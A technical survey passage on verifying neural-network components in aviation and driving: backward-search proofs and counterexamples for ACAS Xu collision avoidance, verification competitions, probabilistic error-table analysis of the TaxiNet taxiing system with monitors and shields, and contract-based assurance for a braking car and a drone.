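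1. They divided all near-collision states into small cells. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, this gave 1,267,200 cells, counting the five possible last advisories and two kinds of vertical motion.
2. For each cell, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last advisory.
3. They ran the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and discarded every state in which the networks would have given a different advisory.
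4. They repeated the second and third steps from the states that remained.

If the search from a cell ends because no earlier states remain, no flight of the rounded system reaches that cell. If it ends because a remaining state lies outside the system's range, the search has found a path from a legitimate start to a near collision.

Such a path might exist only because of the rounding. Bak and Tran therefore took a starting point from the path and simulated the flight with the original networks and unrounded inputs. If the aircraft stayed apart, they made the rounding finer and searched again. They proved that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a near collision in the original one.

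### Near collisions in ideal conditions

The search usually found a near collision in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors, and the original networks produced it too.

In one case the ownship was flying at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system advised a right turn as soon as the intruder came within range and kept advising right turns for almost a minute, but the aircraft still came within 309 feet of each other. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might prevent this by allowing an earlier turn.

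In a second, more troubling case, the intruder was approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the ownship, at 114 feet per second, was already moving clear of its path. The starting positions and speeds that Bak and Tran give imply that the two would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if the ownship had flown straight on. But when they were about 54,500 feet apart, the system advised a weak right turn. It caused a near collision by keeping the ownship turning right until the aircraft were 254 feet apart.

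In a third case, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment the intruder's direction passed straight behind the ownship, where the angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, but they are opposite extremes of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause, which would mean that part of the fault lies in how the designers chose to represent an angle.

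These flights do not contradict the 2017 proofs. In level flight the system uses only five of the 45 networks, and all five are among those for which Katz and colleagues proved properties 3 and 4. But both properties cover only an ownship flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the ownship that the system turned back into danger was flying at 114.

Wider coverage alone would not have been enough. In the first case, the system advised a turn at every step from the moment the intruder came within range, so it would have satisfied the much stronger property "if an intruder is in range, advise a turn" throughout the flight. The flight still ended in a near collision. The open-loop properties were true but did not ensure separation, which depends on the direction and timing of a whole series of turns and on the speeds of both aircraft.

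### A proof for fast aircraft

Many of the near collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried restricting the operational design domain. They limited the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, used finer rounding, and proved that the rounded system then had no near collisions. The proof covered 3.7 million cells and took about 32 minutes. When they tried speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a near collision in the original system at 964. It was marginal, since the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when they lost vertical separation.

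The proof has three limits. It covers only speeds of about 680 to 820 miles per hour, which few unmanned aircraft reach. It also applies only to a system that rounds its inputs, not to the original networks. Engineers could add the rounding to the real system, and Bak and Tran suggest this might help with certification because the system would then behave like a large lookup table. Finally, the analysis checks the separation only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second, so in principle they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

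The backward search was fast compared with earlier work. Julian and Kochenderfer needed 227 processor-hours to analyse a simpler collision-avoidance system by working forwards from its starting states, with both aircraft at fixed speeds. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in roughly two processor-hours, or about a minute on their server. However, the forward method can allow for sensor errors and pilot delay, which the backward search assumed did not occur.

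### What random simulation found

Bak and Tran also tested how well random simulation would have found these problems. They simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the networks, and ran a hundred batches for level flight and a hundred for flights with vertical motion. They chose starting positions and speeds at random from the whole operating range and otherwise used the same assumptions as the search.

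| | Level flight | With vertical motion |
|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe paths per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in an unsafe path, from all simulations (ft/s) | 452 | 343 |
| Fastest ownship in an unsafe path, from the backward search (ft/s) | 882 | 964 |

In level flight, any one batch would probably have shown that the system was unsafe. With vertical motion, the hundred batches found only about seven unsafe paths in total, so at least 93 batches found none. By the formula in the previous section, a batch without failures supports the claim that fewer than about two such encounters in a million are unsafe. That claim would have been true, but engineers would have been wrong to conclude from it that no unsafe paths existed.

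Simulation also found a narrower range of unsafe paths than the search did. In level flight, every unsafe path found by simulation had an intruder flying at 928 feet per second or more, while the search found one with an intruder at 390. Engineers who relied on the simulations might have concluded that the system was safe whenever the ownship was moderately fast or the intruder was slow.

### Reduced risk or no collisions

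A good reply to Bak and Tran's title is that evaluators judge a collision-avoidance system by how many near collisions it prevents, not by whether it prevents every collision. They simulate many encounters with and without the system and compare the counts. No system can guarantee an escape from an intruder that is faster than the ownship and steers towards it, but one that prevents nine in ten near collisions is still very valuable.

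Bak and Tran describe this standard themselves, and their results do not show that the networks fail it. They chose starting conditions to cover the operating range, not to match how often different encounters happen in real airspace. An earlier evaluation, which drew its encounters from statistical models of real flights and included errors in sensing and control, estimated the probability of a near collision at about one in 10,000. Bak and Tran also did not analyse the original table, so it is unclear whether the compression introduced these faults or copied them.

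Comparing totals, however, does not distinguish near collisions that the system failed to prevent from those it created. Suppose that a set of encounters produces 1,000 near collisions without a system and 100 with it. The reduction is 90% whether the system failed to prevent all 100 or created 20 of them. Operators and regulators might accept some created collisions in return for a large overall benefit, but they would need to know about them first. The backward search can find such cases, but it does not show how often they would happen, which a judgement about risk requires.

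Both kinds of evidence are therefore useful, and neither follows from the ten properties. Proving that the network advises a turn in some region does not show how much the system reduces risk or guarantee that the aircraft will stay separated.

### What verifiers can handle now

Tools for proving open-loop properties have improved a great deal since 2017. Their developers compare them each year at the VNN-COMP competition, where every tool gets the same networks, properties and time limits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven tools and 25 sets of problems. The ACAS Xu properties are now one of the smaller sets, with networks of about 13,000 parameters. Each check has a limit of 116 seconds, whereas some of the original checks took days or never finished.

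The best tool, α,β-CROWN, combines sloping-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It solved 2,575 problems in the main part of the competition, proving 1,493 properties and finding 1,082 counterexamples. The runner-up, NeuralSAT, solved 2,437. According to VNN-COMP's website, the organisers scheduled the next round for July 2026 in Lisbon. The latest report listed there is for 2025.

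The largest network in the 2025 competition classifies photographs and has 138 million parameters. The difficulty of verifying a network also depends on what the tool has to prove, and some of the properties for this one allow only a single pixel to change. In another set of problems, a network must still recognise an indoor object when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. One set covers vision transformers, which are from the same family of designs as modern language models. Its two networks had fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and their developers had made them shallow and narrow because vision transformers are hard to verify.

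The tools also make mistakes. Under the strictest rule for accepting counterexamples, three of the seven gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample, 62 times in total. Most errors came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and does not claim to be sound. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one in a million, more counterexamples became valid, and the total rose to 495 across five tools. α,β-CROWN made no such errors under either rule. Kaulen and colleagues found that rounding could make the same input violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. A proof may therefore depend on the hardware that runs the network.

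Closed-loop proofs lag well behind proofs about the network alone. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent competition for closed-loop proofs, which is part of ARCH-COMP. Four tools attempted 12 problems in 2026, the same ones as in 2025. The networks had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

Most of these tools work forwards from a set of possible states. They calculate a set that contains every possible output of the network, then use the physics to find a set that contains every possible next state. Each set is usually a little too large, and the excess carries over into the next step. After many steps, the set may be so large that it includes unsafe states the system could never reach.

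| Outcome in 2026 | Problems |
|---|---|
| At least one tool proved the requirement | Cruise control, a cart with a rotating weight, a unicycle-like vehicle, a single pendulum, spacecraft attitude, a quadrotor, robot navigation |
| Tools found a violation | A simple airplane |
| Proved in some versions, violated in others | A double pendulum, vertical collision avoidance |
| Not solved as stated | Spacecraft docking, balancing a pole on a cart |

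The vertical collision-avoidance problem is related to ACAS Xu and uses nine small networks to advise a pilot to climb or descend. The ownship starts about 130 feet above the intruder, already descending, and must stay at least 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. When the initial descent rate was 19.5 feet per second, the tools proved that the ownship kept this distance under both methods considered for choosing the pilot's acceleration. At 22.5 feet per second, the result depended on the pilot's acceleration, and at 25.5 or more, the tools found violations. The aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally, so the violations are not yet near collisions.

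Spacecraft docking remained unsolved because the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft in a way that the tools handle poorly. Simulations looked safe, but the set of states calculated by one tool, CORA, grew out of control. Another tool, JuliaReach, completed a proof after halving the range of starting speeds. For the pole on a cart, where the controller acts 50 times a second, CORA succeeded only after shrinking each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set of starting states.

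A small change in how the control loop is modeled can also reverse a result. Three tools proved that the single pendulum's controller meets its requirement when it updates its command 20 times a second. The fourth, immrax, modeled the same controller as acting continuously and found a violation.

Developers can train a controller to be easier to verify. In the navigation problem, one controller had ordinary training on single points, and another learned from whole sets of possible states. CORA took 412 seconds to prove the requirement for the first and about 2 seconds for the second.

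## Camera-guided taxiing (TaxiNet): from image errors to the chance of leaving the taxiway

TaxiNet is a network that takes a photograph as input, so researchers can't state its properties in feet and degrees, as they did for the ACAS Xu networks, which take five numbers. Boeing developed TaxiNet for an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway, and researchers have used it to calculate how often a network's errors would make the whole system fail.

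### Why there is no specification over pixels

A camera on the aircraft photographs the taxiway, and TaxiNet uses the picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller steers using these estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture. Both estimates are relative to the line, so they cannot show where the aircraft is at the airport, as *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026) points out.

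Boeing supplied two safety requirements. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline to remain on the taxiway, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the centreline because a larger angle would make it hard to manoeuvre back.

These are requirements for the aircraft. A matching requirement for the network might be that whenever the aircraft is 3 metres left of the line, the output is close to 3 metres left. To prove this, a tool would need a description of every picture the camera could take from that position. Each picture has 360 × 200 pixels in three colours, or 216,000 numbers, which also depend on the sun, rain, tyre marks and dirt on the lens. Nobody has a formula that separates these pictures from all others. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, observe that safety requirements concern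 objects, their positions and how they change over time, not pixels.

One way around this is to train another network to generate pictures from positions, and to analyse it together with the network that processes the pictures. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) takes this approach and compares generated taxiing pictures with held-out ones. Any proof then applies to the generated pictures, so engineers also need evidence that real pictures resemble them closely enough.

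### An error table in place of the camera and the network

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, left the pictures out of their model altogether. The controller receives only the estimates, so the model needs only the probability that each true state *s* leads to each estimate *ŝ*. With *h* for the camera and *f* for the network, as before, this is

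*α(s, ŝ) = Pr[f(h(s)) = ŝ]*

The probability arises because the camera can take many different pictures from the same position. To keep the table small, Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the distance from the line into five bands of 3.2 metres and the heading into three bands of about 23 degrees. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures from Boeing with known positions, and counted the results. These are the counts for heading:

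| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the probabilities. When the aircraft is heading straight, the network classifies its heading as straight with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675, left with probability 0.304 and right with probability 0.021. Overall, it classifies 70% of headings and 62% of positions into the correct band.

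The network mistook a right heading for a left one in 211 pictures, and this error turns out to be dangerous. It rarely made the same mistake about position, with only eight such errors in the table by Păsăreanu and colleagues. Their remark that the network does not make "blatant" errors, such as mistaking the left of the centreline for the right, is therefore nearly true of position but not of heading.

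The rest of the loop is conventional. The controller follows fixed rules, such as "if the aircraft is centred and heading left, turn right", and a simple model of the aircraft determines its next position and heading. Together with the error tables, these form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. It has 15 ordinary states (five positions times three headings), plus error states for exceeding either limit.

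### Three moves along the chain

Suppose the aircraft starts centred and straight. The position table gives a probability of 0.842 that the network reads it as centred, 0.010 as left and 0.148 as right. The controller turns right in two situations: when it reads a left heading and a position that is centred or left, and when it reads a straight heading and a position that is left. The chance of an unnecessary right turn is therefore

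*0.852 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.675 ≈ 0.266*

The chance of an unnecessary left turn is 0.121, and the aircraft continues straight with probability 0.614.

A right turn moves the aircraft into the next band to the right, with a right heading. It then needs to turn left, and does so with probability 0.764. With probability 0.199, the controller commands no turn and the aircraft drifts into the outermost band. With probability 0.037, the controller turns it right again, usually because the network has misclassified the right heading as left, and this takes the aircraft past the 35-degree heading limit. The chance of breaking that limit within two moves is about 0.266 × 0.037, or 1.0%.

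Leaving the taxiway takes at least three moves. The aircraft reaches the outermost band on the right in two moves with probability 0.266 × 0.199 = 0.053. It then leaves the taxiway if the controller again commands no turn (probability 0.172). The chance of leaving on the right in three moves is therefore 0.9%, and the left side adds almost nothing. By the third move, the chance that the aircraft has broken the heading limit has risen to 1.7%.

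The controller in this model would return the aircraft to the centreline from any of the 15 states if every reading were correct, so all the calculated risk comes from the network's errors. But as with the braking car, the network's accuracy alone does not determine the risk.

A probabilistic model checker automates this calculation. It adds up the probabilities of all paths to an error state, whereas a simulation would estimate the total from a sample of paths. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the model checker PRISM, which took less than a tenth of a second for one query with a time limit of 30 steps. The model's size depends on the number of bands, so the method would work equally well for a much larger network.

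However, the model's bands are coarse. If an aircraft is heading straight, any turn away from the line moves it sideways by a whole band, and a second turn in the same direction always breaks the heading limit. So the percentages are useful for comparing designs, but not as forecasts for a real aircraft.

### Confidence in the table

The entries in the table are also estimates. With 211 errors in 1,972 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is about 9% to 12%. The interval is wider for the outermost band on the left, which had only 398 pictures.

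Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to turn the counts into confidence intervals for the final probabilities, at confidence levels from 95% to 99%. This was much slower than the basic calculation, and they could cover only three moves within a two-hour time limit.

Getting even that far required leaving out every error that had not occurred in the data, such as reading a left heading as right. By the formula for a run of passed tests, zero errors in 2,101 pictures supports only the claim that the error rate is below about 0.14%. The calculations with and without these errors could be compared in only one case, the heading limit over two moves, where leaving them out changed the interval very little.

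### The guard

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a runtime monitor that rejects pictures the network is likely to misread. To build it, they recorded the activity of the network's neurons on 5,554 other pictures and used a learning program to search for patterns that occurred only when the position estimate was more than 1 metre wrong or the heading estimate more than 5 degrees wrong. One pattern matched 755 pictures, all of which the network had misread.

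The guard kept the patterns that matched the most pictures. In the set of 11,108, it passed 9,125 pictures (82.1%) and rejected 1,983. Repeating the calculation with error tables for the accepted pictures gives the following results:

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the correct band | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading in the correct band | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Over the heading limit within three moves | 1.7% | 0.8% |
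| Off the taxiway within three moves | 0.9% | 0.4% |

Accuracy improved by only a few percentage points, but the risk fell by more than half. Much of the difference comes from the network making the most dangerous error less often. It classified 4.8% of right headings as left, down from 10.7%.

The guard reduces the system's availability. When it rejects a picture, the camera takes another, and after ten rejections in a row the system aborts. The guard also discards many usable readings, since about 840 of the rejected pictures had the correct heading band. If each new picture failed independently with probability 0.179, the chance of ten failures in a row would be 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues take the very small chance of aborting as a sign that the mechanism works well.

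That conclusion depends heavily on consecutive pictures being independent, which they are not. If a second picture always received the same verdict as the first, the system would abort after nearly 18% of first pictures. The model also ignores any movement of the aircraft between a rejected picture and an accepted one.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

A monitor with a fallback is known as the Simplex architecture. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, a high-performance learned controller normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to a verified safe controller when it detects danger. Engineers therefore do not have to prove that the learned controller is safe.

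They have to prove something about the fallback instead. Let *R* be a set of states from which the fallback can always keep the system safe. The monitor should allow a command *a* from the learned controller only if

*g(s, a, w) ∈ R* for every disturbance *w* within the stated limits

Otherwise, the fallback takes over while the system is still in *R*. For a taxiing aircraft, the fallback might simply brake, and *R* would be the states from which the aircraft can stop before the edge of the taxiway.

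The monitor needs the state *s* to apply this rule. In Boeing's system, only the camera and the network provide information about *s*, and their errors are the reason for having a monitor. TaxiNet's guard avoids this problem by checking the image instead of the aircraft's position, but it therefore does not guarantee that the aircraft will stop in time. The fallback must also work without the failed component. The aircraft can brake without a camera, but it needs one to steer back to the centreline unless it has another way to locate itself.

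Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, designed a monitor, which they call a shield, that allows for perception errors. It uses all the readings so far to work out how likely each position is, and replaces every entry of the error table with a confidence interval. Suppose it puts the probability that the aircraft is left of the line between 40% and 60%. The network now reads "left", which it does with probability 0.7 to 0.9 when the aircraft is on the left and 0.2 to 0.4 when it is on the right. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible probability that the aircraft is on the left is now

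*(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54*

If a right turn is safe only when the aircraft is on the left, the shield allows the turn when the required probability of safety is 0.5 and blocks it at 0.6. The aircraft gets stuck if the shield blocks every action.

Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields on a model based on TaxiNet, with a controller that had learned by trial and error. They simulated 200 runs of 20 steps for each setting. The table shows each shield at the setting with the fewest failures:

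| Information the shield uses | Broke a limit | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| All readings, with single error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| All readings, with intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

The shield with the lowest failure rate never let the aircraft finish, so a failure rate is hard to interpret without the rate of getting stuck. The interval shield also comes with a weak guarantee. At its strictest setting, the guaranteed chance of staying within the limits for 20 steps is at least 36%, whereas 66% of the simulated runs stayed within them.

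An earlier design, *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), has the network output a set of likely positions instead of one. Scarbro and Mangal compared it with their interval shield on another set of simulated readings. The earlier design broke a limit in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the interval shield broke a limit in 32% and got stuck in 46%.

### Bright and dark taxiways

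The 2023 analysis used one error table for all lighting conditions. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues split Boeing's pictures into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet chose the correct heading band for 91.25% of the bright pictures but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

The kinds of error differed too. In dark pictures from an aircraft that was centred and straight, the network read the heading as left 621 times and correctly only 499 times. Each of those 621 errors would make the controller turn right when no turn was needed.

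Watson and colleagues made a separate table for each lighting condition and calculated the chance of breaking either limit over 40 steps, allowing the lighting to change halfway through. They assumed at least a 90% chance that the aircraft starts centred and straight, and took the worst case for the remaining probability.

| Lighting | Worst-case chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
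| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One table for all pictures | 30.7% |

The single table gives a figure about ten times too high for a bright taxiway and much too low for a dark one. Using it amounts to assuming that the light changes at random at every step, which is not true of any real taxiway. The split also suggests restricting the operational design domain to bright conditions, a remedy that the average hides. As with the wet road in the braking example, something on board would have to recognise when conditions are no longer bright.

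Operators may not know in advance how the light will change. For this case, Watson and colleagues proved a bound that covers every order of bright and dark stretches, each 20 steps long. They looked for a condition on the aircraft's starting state with two properties. From any start that meets the condition, the chance of failure in the next stretch is at most *ε*, whether it is bright or dark. And if the aircraft survives the stretch, its state meets the condition again. The chance of surviving *k* stretches is then at least (1 − *ε*)*ᵏ*, so the chance of failure is at most

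*1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ*

With both bright and dark stretches allowed, they proved this for *ε* = 0.306, which gives a bound of 84% after five stretches. That is too high to be useful in practice, but it shows how quickly the risk could build up. For bright stretches alone, they proved it for *ε* = 0.01, which gives a bound of about 5% after five stretches. Watson and colleagues advise taking the high probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the model is so simplified.

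### Are the pictures representative?

All these calculations assume that the test pictures represent what the camera will see in use. The error table has a separate row for each position, so it remains valid if the aircraft spends more time off-centre than it did in the data, but not if the view from a given position changes, for example at an airport with worn paint. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this assumption and leave it to future research.

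Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a way to check whether a safety guarantee still holds in a new environment. Engineers build an error table with confidence intervals and calculate the worst-case safety over the error rates in those intervals. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate, for each state, the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. Wider intervals are more likely to contain the new rates, but they lower the safety that engineers can guarantee.

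In a simulated task of steering to a waypoint, this probability was 65% to 78% in the original environment, where the agent reached the waypoint in every run. It fell to zero in ten altered environments, where the agent reached the waypoint in about half of runs at best. Those changes were large, and Peper and colleagues excluded smaller ones because they could not establish whether the original guarantee still applied. Their overall score is the median across states, so it can look good even if the table is wrong for nearly half of them. They tested the check only on this task and on a simulated car climbing a hill, so it still needs a trial on a system like TaxiNet.

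### Do errors repeat from one picture to the next?

The Markov chain draws the error at each step independently of the one before. On a real taxiway, a shadow that causes an error in one picture will probably cause another a moment later. In an extreme case, the network would always repeat its first heading reading for the second picture. The chance of breaking the heading limit within two moves would then rise from 1% to about 10%, because the same mistake can turn the aircraft in the same direction twice.

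The 2023 model also treated errors in position and heading as independent. Watson and colleagues removed that assumption by using one table for both quantities together, but they still treated errors in successive pictures as independent. The interval shield lets error rates vary slightly from step to step, but this would not cover a shadow that makes the same error nearly certain for several pictures in a row.

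*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by treating a whole run as a single observation. In the simplest version, engineers record 99 runs, note the largest perception error in each, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. With a probability of at least 95%, every error in a new run will be no larger than the 95th value. This guarantee holds however the errors within a run depend on each other, as long as the new run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones.

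A forward calculation of possible states, like those in the closed-loop competition, then treats the perception error as an extra disturbance within this limit. A single limit for all states is often too loose to prove anything, so Geng and colleagues calculate different limits for different regions, such as those where the network is less accurate. They tested the method on the simulated hill-climbing car and on a one-tenth-scale racing car, not on an aircraft. The method does not require the errors to be independent, but the recorded runs still have to be representative.

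### Conditions nobody listed

The bound for unknown lighting covers any order of bright and dark stretches, but not dusk, glare or a wet surface that reflects the lights. Watson and colleagues rely on an expert to list the conditions and supply pictures of each. They assume that the light changes in distinct steps, and leave gradual changes to future work. Adding a third condition is easy once someone has thought of it and collected the pictures. Until then, the calculation gives no probability for it, and the aircraft is protected only if a monitor flags the pictures as unreliable.

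## Emergency braking behind another car: combining proofs, assumptions and tests

The TaxiNet calculations relied mainly on counts of how often the network misread a picture. A carmaker usually has several kinds of evidence. It may have a proof about its own braking software, a supplier's guarantee for the radar, track measurements of the brakes, and only test results for the camera. Vin, Miller and colleagues (2025) built ScenicProver, a tool that combines such evidence into one claim about the whole vehicle. They tried it on a simulated car that must brake before it gets too close to the car in front.

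### The car and its contracts

The car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera. A filter outputs the median of the three readings as the distance estimate. A conventional controller uses this estimate to choose how hard to accelerate or brake. A safety filter replaces the controller's command with full braking if the estimate is below a threshold that depends on speed.

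The camera represents a learned component, but the case study contains no neural network. Each simulated sensor adds an error to the true distance. The radar sometimes reads too high, more often when the car ahead is narrow. The laser sometimes reads too low in rain or snow. The camera has a small random error in all conditions.

A contract is a pair (*A*, *G*), in which *A* is an assumption about a component's inputs and environment and *G* is a guarantee about its outputs. A run of the system satisfies the contract if

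*A ⇒ G*

which means that either the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. A contract with an unrealistic assumption is therefore easy to satisfy and worth little.

The main contracts in the case study are these:

- Perception: whenever the car is behind another, the estimated distance is within 10 centimetres of the true one.
- Control: if the estimate is no more than 10 centimetres above the threshold, the command is full braking.
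- Brakes: after a command for full braking, the car is 0.9 metres per second slower at the next step, or has stopped.

The contract for the whole car guarantees that the car always stays more than 5 metres from the one in front. It assumes that the car starts at rest and outside the threshold, that neither car exceeds 5.4 metres per second (about 19 km/h), and that neither slows by more than 0.9 metres per second in one step. It also assumes that the gap changes only through the two cars' relative speed, which excludes a third car cutting in.

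### From the parts to the distance

An example with invented numbers shows how the fourth guarantee follows from the other three. A step lasts a tenth of a second, the threshold is 7.5 metres, and the car is approaching a stationary one at 5.4 metres per second.

1. At 7.51 metres, the estimate could be as high as 7.61, so the safety filter need not act. The car travels another 0.54 metres before the next step.
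2. At 6.97 metres, the estimate is at most 7.07. This is below 7.6, so the filter commands full braking.
3. The speed falls to zero in six steps, during which the car covers 0.54 + 0.45 + 0.36 + 0.27 + 0.18 + 0.09 = 1.89 metres.

The car stops 5.08 metres away, 8 centimetres more than required. If the estimate could be a metre too high, braking might not start until 6.07 metres, and the car would then stop 4.18 metres away.

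Combining the components' contracts in this way is called composition. One component's guarantee can satisfy an assumption in the next component's contract. For example, the guarantee about the brakes applies when the controller commands braking. The result is a contract for the combined component, which is usually awkward because it contains many thresholds and estimates that are not in the regulator's requirements.

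One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much. For example, "within 10 centimetres in all weather" refines "within 50 centimetres in dry weather", so evidence for the first is also evidence for the second. For the car, Vin and colleagues had to show that the combined contract refines the one people want, "always more than 5 metres away". They proved this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A program called Pacti handled many of the simpler operations automatically, but stopping distances involve products of variables, and no algorithm can settle every question of that kind.

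When the evidence for a contract is statistical, the tool also has to combine probabilities. If one contract holds in at least a fraction *p₁* of runs and another in at least *p₂*, both hold in at least

*p₁ + p₂ − 1*

This formula adds the failure rates. If perception violates its contract in at most 4% of runs and the brakes violate theirs in at most 1%, at least one of them fails in at most 5% of runs. The formula remains valid if both fail for the same reason, because failures that occur in the same run only reduce the share of runs with a failure.

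### Two contracts for different conditions

Vin and colleagues imagined that the sensors' makers guarantee an accuracy of 10 centimetres under stated conditions. The radar's guarantee applies when the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's applies when there is no rain or snow. Both guarantees apply in about 35% of the simulated conditions.

In those conditions the median must also be accurate, whatever the camera reads. Suppose the car ahead is 20 metres away, the radar reads 19.95 and the laser 20.08. If the camera reads 35, the median is 20.08, and if it reads 3, the median is 19.95. Engineers can therefore leave the learned component unverified there, because the median never falls outside the range between the two trusted sensors' readings.

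In the other 65%, at least one guarantee does not apply, so the evidence has to come from simulation. The tool builds on Scenic, a programming language for describing a range of possible scenes and how likely each one is. It draws scenes at random, runs them in a simulator and checks the contract at every step. The simulator provides the true distance, so these tests have the oracle that a collection of road photographs lacks.

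The perception system now has two contracts with the same guarantee, one for each set of conditions. Vin and colleagues join them with a new operation, the weak merge. The merged contract assumes that either set of conditions holds and guarantees that at least one of the two guarantees does. An older operation, the strong merge, assumes both sets at once, which would be useless here because no run meets both. The weak merge can lose precision when the guarantees differ. For example, merging "within 10 centimetres when dry" with "within 50 centimetres in rain" gives only "within 50 centimetres".

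If a fraction *q* of runs falls under the first contract, the merged one holds in at least

*q p₁ + (1 − q) p₂*

of runs. The tool can usually tell from the opening scene which contract applies, since the weather and the width of the car ahead do not change. When the proved contract applies, it counts the run as a pass without simulating it, and spends the time on another case.

The whole argument then has six pieces:

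| Claim | Evidence | Strength in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| The distance estimate is accurate in the guaranteed conditions | Makers' guarantees and a Lean proof about the median | Certain |
| The estimate is accurate in the other conditions | Simulation | At least 93.34% of runs |
| The speedometer is exact | Assumption | Certain |
| The safety filter brakes below the threshold | Lean proof | Certain |
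| Full braking slows the car as stated | Assumption, which separate brake tests could support | At least 99% of runs |
| Together, these claims keep the car 5 metres away | Lean proof | Certain |

The controller is not in the table because the argument does not depend on its behavior. The safety filter can override any choice the controller makes, as the fallback can in the Simplex architecture.

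### What the combination gained

Vin and colleagues compared two analyses of the car, one with the makers' guarantees and one without, each using eight hours of simulation. The counts below exclude runs that the tool rejected as unusable.

| | Without guarantees | With guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Runs simulated | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Runs counted as passes without simulation | 0 | 1,876 |
| Runs that broke the perception contract | 220 | 197 |
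| Share of runs that passed | 93.88% | 96.43% |
| Perception contract holds in at least | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Car keeps its distance in at least | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last row is the row above it minus 1 percentage point for the brakes. The perception and brake figures each have 99.9% confidence, so their combined confidence is 99.8%. The analysis with guarantees reached 93.27% after 15 minutes, more than the analysis without them reached in eight hours.

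Vin and colleagues present 91.55% as the result of testing the car as a single block. In their printed assurance case for that figure, however, the simulation tested only the perception contract, and the rest of the argument used the same proofs and the same assumed brakes. The gain of three points therefore comes from the sensor guarantees rather than from dividing the car into parts. A test that only counted how often the car came within 5 metres might have given a higher figure than either, because one reading that is off by 11 centimetres breaks the perception contract for a whole run but seldom brings the car too close.

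Their second case is a cleaner comparison. A simulated inspection drone must stay at least 1 metre from a wall and from the floor. It locates itself by satellite and by a system that combines a camera with motion sensors. For each surface, it uses the shorter of the two estimated distances. A speed limiter caps its approach speed at (*m* − 3.2) metres per second, where *m* is the estimated distance in metres, or at a fixed maximum if that is lower. The drone may therefore approach the wall at 1 metre per second when it estimates that it is 4.2 metres away, and must stop approaching at 3.2 metres. The contract also requires progress when the drone has plenty of room, so it cannot pass by just hovering.

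Here the baseline did test the whole drone, which passed all 1,752 runs in eight hours. This supports a success rate of at least 99.61% at 99.9% confidence. The combined analysis simulated 1,738 runs, also without a failure, and counted another 1,980 as passes because proofs and sensor guarantees covered them. This raised the lower bound to 99.81%.

The limit on failures fell from 8.45% to 5.41% for the car and from 0.39% to 0.19% for the drone. The reduction depends on what share of conditions the guarantees cover. Covering a third lowers the limit by about a third, and a tenfold reduction requires covering about 90%.

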